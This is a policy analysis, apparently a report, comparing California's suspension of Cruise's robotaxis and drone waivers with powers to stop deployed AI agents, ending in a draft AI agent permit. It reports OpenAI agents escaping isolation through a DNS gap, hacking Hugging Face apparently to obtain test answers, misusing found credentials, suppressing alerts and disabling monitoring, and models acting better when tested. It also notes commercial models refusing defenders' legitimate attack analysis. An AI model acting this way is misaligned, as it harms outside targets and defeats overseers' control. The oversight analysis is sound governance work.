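Cruise had a reasonable argument for keeping its permission. By its own count, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before that night, and the sequence of events was very unusual. Taking every car off the road for a rare fault could even lead to more deaths if the cars were otherwise safer than human drivers. But the argument relied on Cruise's data, which the DMV had just stopped trusting.

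Cutting the fleet further would not have fixed the fault either. Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet about two months before the crash. Halving the fleet should roughly halve the number of blocked streets, which was the problem in August, but any remaining car would still have dragged the woman in the same situation.

Under the DMV's suspension, Cruise could still test with safety drivers, and the DMV had no authority over its cars in Arizona or Texas. A few days later, Cruise chose to pause driverless service everywhere. The CPUC's permission for driverless rides depended on the DMV's, so it lapsed automatically on the day of the suspension. Even if the DMV lifted its suspension, the CPUC could keep its own permission withdrawn, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

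Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not pause the suspension. A similar arrangement would give drone waiver holders some protection without slowing down the FAA. On the morning of the order, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director to ask for another solution, but the DMV went ahead with the suspension.

| | Cruise | Sky Elements, the Orlando light show company |
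|---|---|---|
| Speed | 22 days after the crash | Within six days of the accident |
| Grounds | Unsafe cars and misleading information, both set out in public | Not published in detail |
| Scope | Driverless cars in California | Drone shows nationwide |
| Route back | Show that it had fixed the faults and explain its reporting; it never regained the permits | A new waiver after 16 weeks, at first for one site |

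Much of the difference in speed comes from who saw the accident. Thousands of people watched the drones fall, while the DMV waited 11 days for a video that Cruise had on the first morning. The DMV then took another 11 days to act. That is slow for an order legally based on the need for an immediate stop to protect public safety, though much faster than the FAA's action against the drone pilot Ralph Rebaya.

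The DMV set no end date for the suspension. To get its permits back, Cruise had to identify the root cause of the crash, show that it had tested its changes, explain why it had not shared complete data at first, and describe its new procedures for sharing such data.

### What the fines added

Three agencies penalized Cruise for incomplete reporting, all of them long after its driverless cars had stopped running.

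The CPUC counted 15 days between its phone call from Cruise and the arrival of the full video. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. An administrative law judge at the CPUC asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each day. Cruise raised its offer to match, and in June 2024 the commission approved a settlement for that sum. This was the maximum under the section the judge used for the calculation. Claims Journal (2024) called it the maximum the commission could impose, but the CPUC had also cited a section with penalties of up to $100,000 per offense. That section is written for public utilities and may not have suited a taxi company.

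In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. Federal rules required a written description of events before and after the crash, and Cruise had omitted the dragging from both its one-day and ten-day reports. It first described the dragging in a report on November 3, 2023, a month after the crash. A check of its other crash reports found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

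The criminal case ended in November 2024. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility. The prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, a compliance program and annual reports, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the US Attorney's Office for Northern California.

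This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm blamed the omissions on poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Its best evidence was that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. The prosecutors acknowledged the video but relied on the written report, which Cruise had not corrected. A company may also accept a charge because a trial would cost more, so the admission does not prove what individual employees intended. The CPUC did not have to resolve the question, because under its rules an omission can be a violation without any intent to mislead.

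The three penalties came to about $2.1 million and may well make other companies more careful about what they write in crash reports. But a fine could not have kept a Cruise car from dragging another pedestrian, and the first one came more than eight months after the crash. The suspension stopped the cars the day it was issued, and it put the burden of proving them safe on Cruise rather than the DMV.

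NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report, every 90 days for two years, how many vehicles it ran and how many miles they drove in each zip code, along with software updates and known traffic violations. A regulator needs such figures to calculate a crash rate, and most drone waivers don't require them. The requirement came too late to be of much use, because the business was about to close.

### The end of the service

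Cruise cut its workforce by 24 percent in December 2023, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. In February 2025 Cruise confirmed that the robotaxi service would not return, and GM kept the technology for the driver assistance system in its own cars.

The suspension probably contributed to GM's decision to stop funding Cruise, since Cruise spent the following year without driverless service in its home city, but GM may have had other reasons to end an expensive project. Cruise could still test with safety drivers during the suspension.

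The California Assembly paper describes the permit as "revoked", though the DMV only suspended it. An undated CPUC list, *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, still marks Cruise's permission as suspended. If a company never returns, an open-ended suspension has the same effect as revocation, without the agency having to decide to end the permission.

### Narrower powers since 2026

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. It can also limit operating hours or require a safety driver. A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

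With these powers, the DMV could have ordered the fleet reduction that it had to negotiate in August 2023. It is less clear how much they would have helped after the October crash. Restricting Cruise to quiet streets would have made a repeat less likely, but the DMV would have had to choose the right restriction using information from a company it no longer believed. Requiring safety drivers would have addressed the danger directly, but the suspension already did nearly the same thing, since Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers.

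The new rules also require companies to report crashes under any type of permit, as well as system failures and every time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The DMV had previously learned about stuck cars from social media and the news. New applicants for ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and submit a structured safety case.

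The CPUC's requirements remain separate, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The commission tightened its own reporting rules in November 2024 with its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

As of June 2026, the DMV had taken action against only Cruise and Pony.ai since driverless testing began. Pony.ai is a smaller developer whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Both cases predate the new powers, so there was no record yet of how the DMV would use them.

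One of the new measures still relies on companies to report their own cars' violations. Police can now write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger to others. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so if a company failed to forward a notice, the DMV might never learn about it. The rules set no penalty for the violation itself.

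## Who can stop an AI agent after it has been deployed?

As of December 2026, the power to stop a deployed AI agent lies mostly with the company that makes the underlying model and the organization that deploys the agent. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in a day because the company needed a permit to operate them there, but no US law requires a permit to run an AI agent. American governments can demand reports, seek fines and sue. The European Union can go further and order a model off the market.

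### What the developer can shut off

An AI agent combines a model with software that carries out the steps the model proposes, such as opening a file. The software describes the task to the model, then reports the result of each step and requests the next one. Most commercial agents depend on a model running on computers that its developer controls, directly or through a cloud company. The developer can therefore stop an agent by refusing its requests, wherever the agent's software runs, although programs the agent has already started elsewhere can keep running.

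A developer can stop one customer's agents by closing the account, or everyone's by withdrawing the model. It can also limit a model to chosen users from the start. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations that could use it to secure their software, citing the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job using a model on the company's research computers and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), attributes the delay to the computers running the model, which check whether the job still has permission and briefly store the answer. Because the check happens there, it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. If the central system fails, the output also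 stops. In this respect the permission resembles a waiver that expires unless the FAA renews it, but with a term of seconds.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training that was meant to be offline sent a question to an outside chatbot. It used a gap it had found in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

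The 35-second figure applies to research jobs, so it does not show how fast OpenAI could stop an agent that a customer is running. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's November 18 document *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company relies on isolation and monitoring during research, and after release relies more on the model's training, software that blocks dangerous requests, and investigations of suspicious accounts.

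The September pause was OpenAI's second in two months. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by trial and reward. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches the highest risk level without adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) noted in July that this commitment is voluntary. EU law requires the leading developers to adopt such a policy, but each developer still writes its own.

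A company that pauses alone also risks losing ground to competitors. An agreement to pause together may break antitrust law. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development. A bill described by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) would let companies coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models if they give written notice first.

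### Taking away an agent's keys

The organization that puts an agent to work, usually called the deployer, controls the credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, that the agent uses to read email, move money or change code. If a retailer's agent starts ordering stock that nobody wants, the retailer can cancel the agent's payment card while still letting it answer customers, or remove all its credentials at once. The retailer can intervene more precisely than the developer because it knows what the agent is for.

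Revoking an agent's credentials stops it only if it has no other way in. TechSpot reports that OpenAI agents used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and that another model published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a task. A deployer cannot cancel a credential it did not issue. The deployer's own monitoring may also fail. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The controls on credentials therefore need to be kept where the agent has no permission to change them.

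The services an agent visits can also refuse it. TechSpot reported in September that Amazon was blocking Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's. Amazon had commercial reasons, but a website can block a dangerous agent the same way if it can recognize one.

### Who noticed the July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a test environment the company had tried to isolate. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that the company never meant to release.

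Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorting security alerts connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and told the police, without yet knowing whose agents these were. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

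It is less clear when OpenAI noticed. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team discovered the activity internally. Sources told Reuters that the company had not noticed for a week, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's later report, as 日本時事新聞 summarizes it, dates the start of the security response to July 5, after the agents had misused an internal software service and contributed to a failure there. The agents hacked Hugging Face between July 9 and 13, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI's staff probably first saw trouble on their own network and did not realize that the agents had reached someone else's. If so, they had a warning four days before the break-in.

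OpenAI controlled the models, the computers and the test, so it could have stopped everything at once if it had understood what was happening. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hostile actions, an average of about three a minute over four days. At that pace, a stop that takes 35 seconds allows about two more actions, and the two and a half hours of September would allow about 450. All of the actions went ahead because the attack went unnoticed for four days. The actions came in bursts, and ten thousand agents could do much more in 35 seconds, but in this attack earlier detection would have helped far more than a faster off switch.

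In another case, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

### What governments can order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new users, while recall means taking it back from existing users or disabling it for them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

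This power is aimed at products, and the Act largely exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. The Commission would therefore have had little to withdraw in the case of OpenAI's prototype. It could in principle have acted against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Two U.S. states have passed laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents, but neither law lets an official order a model offline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both states enforce these duties with fines.

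The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft. The state definitions mostly require harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The federal draft would not require harm, but it leaves out deception. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it is doubtful that California's law required a report. A drone pilot whose battery fails over an empty field may also have no duty to report it.

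California has therefore turned to an older area of law. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from those he considers risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the July attack "entirely foreseeable", and *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he counts it among 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. That complaint is fair, since Anthropic's agents have also broken into outside organizations, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

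Bonta sued OpenAI almost four months after the company admitted responsibility. The DMV could stop Cruise's cars before defending its decision, whereas Bonta must persuade a judge before OpenAI has to change anything. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that has demanded transparency and accountability from the company, which is a weaker measure than a lawsuit.

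The federal government has come closest to running a permit system, though without a statute behind it. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of models before release. At the government's request, OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. In July the administration cleared a general launch, which the Center for American Progress saw as formalizing a practice of government approval. OpenAI could formally have refused. In August five senators wrote a letter complaining about the administration's unpredictable decisions and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Drone companies have made the same complaint about waivers, but the FAA has a published rule and an application form, and it sends denial letters.

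This review also happens before release. An administration may find it harder to ask a company to withdraw a model that millions of people already use at work than to ask it to delay a launch.

### Models that nobody can take back

All of these powers are much weaker against a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't refuse these users' requests, because the requests never reach it. Users can also train the model further, which can remove its safeguards, and they don't have to install a corrected version.

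Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. If someone found a dangerous ability in the model, Moonshot could take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same. In practice, an EU recall order could not require more, because neither Moonshot nor the Commission knows where all the copies are. The FAA has the same difficulty with drone owners who never applied for any permission.

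Some control remains over the people who run the model, but someone has to find them first. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which many users rent from cloud companies that can close their accounts. Deployers can also cancel credentials, websites can block agents, and prosecutors can bring charges.

Hugging Face's experience in July is also the best recent argument for open weights. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A ban on such models would have slowed the people who stopped the attack without affecting the attacker, which ran on a company's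 own models.

### Proposals for licences

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the federal government a power like the DMV's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Other proposals would go further or do much less.

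| Proposal | Who needs permission, and for what | Main power to stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers, before releasing an advanced model | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers, whose models government staff would test before internal or public use | Blocking release; emergency orders to halt |
| FRONTIER Act | No licence for models, but outside verifiers need one | Blocking dangerous models |
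| Ban Superintelligence Act | AI labs, before working on "advanced" AI | Refusing credentials; prison terms of up to 20 years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | The largest developers must be able to shut their systems down |

Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws.

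A licence for release would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during a test inside the company. The SAFE AI Act comes closer because it covers internal use, though an agent that escapes while government staff are testing it would be just as dangerous. The Ban Superintelligence Act would apply earliest. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have access to companies' data centers and could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changes. This would keep the rule from going out of date, but it would also give one official great power over an industry, and companies could not know far ahead which projects would need a permit.

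Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three they compare, but they object to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Putting the emergency power first seems right, since it needs less preparation than a testing program. But an official with no testers and few incident reports would have to rely on whatever the company chose to share, as the DMV did in the first weeks after the Cruise crash.

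The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent organizations. This would spare the government from hiring hundreds of specialists, but a verifier that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license and oversee the verifiers. The version that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarized in July would also require developers to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A similar arrangement may begin before any bill passes, because the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

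A licence also costs money, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. Most of the bills reduce this problem by covering only the most powerful models or the largest developers. They therefore leave out a small firm that builds an unsafe agent on someone else's licensed model. Foreign developers who publish their weights may not apply for a licence.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most modest proposal. Its supporters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argue that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The failed shutdown in September suggests that such a law is needed. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. However, it would still leave the decision to use the switch to the company.

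### Identifiers for agents

Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. One proposed remedy is to give every agent an identifier, like an aircraft's registration number, linked to information about its developer, its deployer and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues set out such a scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and thought identifiers most worthwhile where agents can do a lot of harm, for example by making payments. A bank could refuse to deal with agents that had no identifier, which would give deployers a reason to adopt identifiers without a law.

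An identifier helps most with agents whose owners want to behave well. The July agents used stolen credentials and other people's accounts, and nothing would have made them present a valid identifier. Remote ID appears to have the same limit for drones, since its receivers cannot detect a drone that isn't broadcasting. Identifiers could still help investigators rule out legitimate traffic, leaving them less to search.

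Identifying agents by number could also reduce their users' privacy. If an agent books a clinic appointment and buys a train ticket under the same number, the two companies could combine their records and learn a good deal about its user. Issuing a new number for each task would reduce this risk, but someone would need to keep a protected list linking the numbers to a responsible company. Websites could also use identifiers against competitors as well as dangerous agents, as Amazon's blocking suggests.

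### Releasing a model in stages

Developers already practice conditional release, in which a model goes first to a few users and then, if nothing goes wrong, to more. A problem is much easier to undo when it is found among fifty partners than after a general launch. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It also offers stronger abilities in cybersecurity and biology only to people it has vetted.

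The main objection is that the company or the government chooses who benefits. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted cyber defenders only after OpenAI's agents had attacked it. A small hospital or a town's water utility is even less likely to be included from the start. Vetting more defenders in advance would help, but it would also give thieves more accounts to steal.

Staged release also produces less evidence than it seems to if early users don't report what they see, as happened with many of the drone permissions. The developer can reverse any stage before the last only while it keeps the model weights private.

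## What would a revocable permit for an AI agent need?

The bills in Congress mostly concern the release of powerful models. A drone waiver covers only one company doing one kind of job with one kind of machine, so the closest equivalent would be a permit for a particular AI agent at work. Suppose a large retailer uses an agent to issue refunds, and a government agency has the power to license that agent, which no US agency does. The retailer would hold the permit because it chooses the agent's task and issues its credentials, whereas the developer of the underlying model may supply thousands of unrelated businesses.

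### A one-page draft

The draft takes most of its parts from the Drone Express waiver and adds the routine reports and incident deadline that the waiver lacks. The figures are illustrative.

*Permit to operate an AI agent. Holder: the retailer, which may not transfer this permit. Responsible Person: the retailer's head of payments.*

1. Task. The agent may read a customer's order and refund the card that paid for it. It may do nothing else.
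2. Limits. No refund may exceed $200, and no customer may receive more than $500 a month. No more than 1,000 copies may run at once.
3. Configuration. This permit covers one version of one model, one set of instructions and one list of tools. Before changing any of these, the holder must repeat the acceptance tests and send the agency the results. A new model requires an amended permit.
4. Access. The agent may use only credentials that the holder issues for this task. They expire every 15 minutes unless a system outside the agent's control renews them.
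5. Responsible Person. This person or a deputy must be on call whenever the agent is running, and may stop it without anyone's approval.
6. Records. The holder must log every action in a store that the agent cannot alter, and keep the log for two years.
7. Checking. Separate software must compare every action with these conditions and stop any copy that appears to break one. If staff cannot rule out a shared fault within 30 minutes, every copy must stop.
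8. Monthly report. The holder must report actions, violations, false alarms and stops on the agency's form. A named official must reply within 14 days.
9. Incidents. Within 24 hours, the holder must report any action outside the task, any attempt to evade a control, and any fault that affects more than 20 customers, even if nobody lost money.
10. Stopping. Each month, the holder must test that it can stop every copy within a minute and that staff can take over.
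11. Expiry. This permit ends after 12 months. A renewal application must include log entries that the agency selects.
12. Cancellation. The agency may suspend or cancel this permit at any time, with written reasons. The holder may have a hearing within 10 days, but the agent stays off until then. The agency must publish every suspension and cancellation.

Provisions 8 and 12 put duties on both the agency and the retailer, while the Drone Express waiver puts duties only on the company. The FAA would therefore not violate the waiver if it never checked the company's compliance.

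### How these parts worked elsewhere

Most of the parts have a track record with drones, and Cruise supplies some evidence on incident reports.

| Part | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | Inspectors saw a crop-spraying drone fly too close to a tractor, and the company lost its exemption | Several Drone Express limits are in an application that the FAA does not publish |
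| Configuration | Drone Express must apply again to fly a different model | The FAA does not evaluate the software, and the company tests its own upgrades |
| Responsible Person | The FAA knows whom to ask for records | After the Orlando accident, the only published penalty fell on the pilot |
| Records | Missing documents helped the FAA make its case against the crop-spraying company | Companies write their own logs, and inspectors have little to compare them with |
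| Regular reports | One operator's reports revealed forbidden night flights | Nobody acted on them for four months |
| Incident reports | Regulators could penalize Cruise for leaving out the dragging | Drone pilots need not report most failures that hurt no one |
| Expiry | The waiver ends even if no official acts | A slow renewal can ground a careful operator |
| Cancellation | The FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver within six days | The FAA took 88 days to withdraw the crop-spraying exemption |

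Some of the draft's corrections for these failures are weaker than they look. It requires a named official to reply to each report, but that official can still send a form letter. A fixed reporting form is a more dependable improvement. In its 2016 audit, the DOT OIG found that FAA inspectors filed everything from staff meetings to citizens' complaints under the same drone label, which made trends hard to spot.

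Records are difficult to make reliable because the permit holder still produces them. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a digital certificate for each use of an AI system, with an expiry date and a public revocation status. An engine would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on outsiders, human control and auditability, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold. Each certificate would carry a cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence behind it, so a company could not rewrite its log after an accident without detection. However, a false entry would get a valid fingerprint too. For refunds, the agency could compare the log with the card company's records, which the retailer does not control.

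The Drone Express waiver requires the company to stop flying as soon as it safely can after any breach. A company with one drone loses a few minutes, but the same clause would work badly for AI agents. A retailer with 1,000 agents might break some condition several times an hour, and stopping all of them each time would make the service unusable. Provision 7 therefore stops one copy at first, and the others only if they may share the fault.

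The incident deadline raises a different problem, because a company that reports its own mistake gives the agency a reason to cancel its permit. Conventional aviation reduces the fear of reporting by accepting anonymous safety reports and not punishing the people who send them, as Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* explains. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways of governing AI systems in use, discusses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal that the EU's AI incident rules adopt two aviation principles, keeping reporting separate from liability and having an independent body investigate.

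A permit could protect a holder from fines for an incident it reported on time, but not sensibly from suspension, since a prompt report does not make a faulty agent safe. The FAA's 2026 enforcement policy moves away from this kind of protection.

### Detection delay and stopping time

The following example uses assumed numbers to show which of these provisions matters most. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, and one action in 10,000 breaks a condition. Together they take 60,000 actions an hour, six of which are violations. The table applies that rate to delays from the cases described earlier.

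| How long the agents keep running | Violations at the assumed rate |
|---|---|
| Four months, as with the unread drone reports | About 17,000 |
| 88 days, from the crop-spraying inspection to withdrawal | About 12,700 |
| 22 days, from the Cruise crash to the suspension | About 3,200 |
| Four days, the length of the attack on Hugging Face | About 580 |
| Two and a half hours, as in OpenAI's failed shutdown in September | 15 |
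| One hour | 6 |
| 35 seconds, OpenAI's stopping time for research jobs | 0.06 |

Cutting the delay from four months to an hour would prevent more than 99.9 percent of the violations. Making a 35-second stop instantaneous would prevent about one violation in every 17 shutdowns. At any steady violation rate, the hour would allow about 100 times as many violations as the stop because it is about 100 times as long. If a bad update made the agents break a condition once in every 100 actions, the hour would allow 600 violations and the stop about six more.

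A well-equipped company can realistically aim to pause suspicious activity within an hour of detecting it. After the July break-in, OpenAI set a goal of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detection and pausing the activity if staff cannot dismiss the alert within another 30, according to TechSpot. Violations that look normal could continue much longer, because the hour starts only when something looks suspicious.

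A stop that fails, as OpenAI's did in September, is a more serious problem than a slow one, which is why provision 10 includes a monthly test. Speed starts to matter when software detects violations within seconds, or when a single action can do great damage.

Fast detection also takes a lot of staff and computing power. The agency would need to read a random sample of about 30,000 log entries to have a 95 percent chance of including even one violation, which would take 500 hours at a minute each. Software therefore has to check every action, and it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one proper action in 1,000, it would raise 60 false alarms an hour alongside the six real ones. At ten minutes per alert, the retailer would need 11 people reviewing them at all times. OpenAI's Sam Altman put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models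 use.

The retailer's agents would take 30,000 actions in half an hour, which would also give the agency far more data than the FAA has on most drone operations. If a reliable check found no violations among those actions, the agency could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about one in 10,000, at least for that kind of work. A permit for an agent could therefore set a maximum violation rate that the agency could measure, which no drone waiver does.

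### Where an agent differs from a drone

**Copies.** Copies of an agent share their faults, as Cruise's cars did, but a retailer can add more copies in a minute. A customer who finds wording that tricks one copy into paying a refund can use it on the other 999 and post it online. An agency would also struggle to check whether a retailer was staying within its limit on copies. A drone has a registration number and a physical location, while a retailer could start 5,000 copies in a data center without anyone outside noticing. The card company's records might show the extra refunds, but not how many copies made them.

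**No place or airframe.** The FAA can describe much of a drone's risk by its weight, height and route, but an agent's risk depends mainly on what it can reach. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU AI Act, finds that the dangers often arise in new settings or when agents gain new abilities to act, which may have little to do with the purpose their makers intended. If the retailer gave its refund agent an email account to send receipts, the agent could write to anyone, though its stated purpose would be the same. The list of tools and the credentials in the draft therefore serve the same purpose as a drone's map and altitude limit. They work quite well because the bank or database can refuse an action that the credentials don't cover, whereas nothing physically stops most drones from climbing above 400 feet.

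For handling new versions of an agent, aviation has a more useful precedent than the drone waiver. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft. If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all unchanged, its approval carries over. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyze the effects and repeat the affected parts of the approval. The test is whether a change affects the link between the tool's output and the safety goals, regardless of the change's size.

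The retailer would have to retest the refund agent after a new model version and show that the old tests still applied during a holiday sale with different return rules. It could do neither if the developer changed the model without notice or retired the approved version. A workable permit would therefore depend on a contract in which the developer offers fixed versions and warns of changes.

Aviation's main method is to trace each line of aircraft code to a written requirement. Zietsman does not think this would work on AI models, because nobody can trace the numbers inside a trained model this way, and the model may give different answers to the same question. He proposes applying the method to the agent's written instructions, which stay the same until someone edits them. By his scoring method, 37 percent of such documents fall below an acceptable standard. Clear instructions don't guarantee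 that an agent will follow them, but without them an inspector could not tell whether a generous refund violated the retailer's policy or followed it.

**Behavior during tests.** Language models can sometimes recognize a test and may then behave better than they do at work. A drone flies the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, though its pilot may not. If the agent behaves better when tested, the acceptance tests in provision 3 would overstate its safety. The agency could reduce this problem by using fictitious customers to request refunds they are not owed from the live service. It could also compare the violation rate in the tests with the rate in the logs. A large gap would be reason enough to disregard the tests, even though it would not show why the agent behaved differently.

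When the FAA suspended Sky Elements' waiver, the company's customers lost a show. If the refund agent stops, the retailer may no longer have enough staff to do the agent's work, and suppliers' software that waits for its decisions may stop too. An agency that knows this will hesitate to suspend the permit, so provision 10 also tests whether people can take over.

Ending an agent's authority does not by itself release the company from the agent's later promises, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorized remains bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing that its authority has ended. If the agency suspended the permit at noon and a copy of the agent that was still running promised a refund five minutes later, the retailer might well owe the refund. The paper proposes sending each revocation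 immediately to software run by everyone who deals with the agent, which would then refuse the agent's requests. It also proposes canceling every credential derived from the agent's own, so that any helper agents it had started would lose their authority too. The second measure is easier to adopt because the retailer controls those credentials. The first would protect a bank that runs the right software but would do little for a shopper typing into a chat window.

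A revocable permit would need an agency to enforce it, and nobody has a staff for AI agents comparable to the FAA's for aircraft. The FAA had thousands of inspectors and decades of authority over aircraft before it issued its first drone waiver, and it still inspected few of the holders. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, found that even the FAA may have trouble acquiring the expertise to govern AI within aviation. The federal government has not claimed the legal power to require permits either. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory licensing or permitting.

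Several recent proposals would give the job to an industry body. According to Lawfare, Google has adopted the idea of a federally supervised organization like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and the Treasury Secretary has reportedly helped develop another version. Such a body could pay specialists more than a government agency can, but it would depend on money from the companies it supervises. The proposals also cover only the few firms that build the leading models, not the thousands of retailers that might use them.

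### Aviation as a model for AI rules

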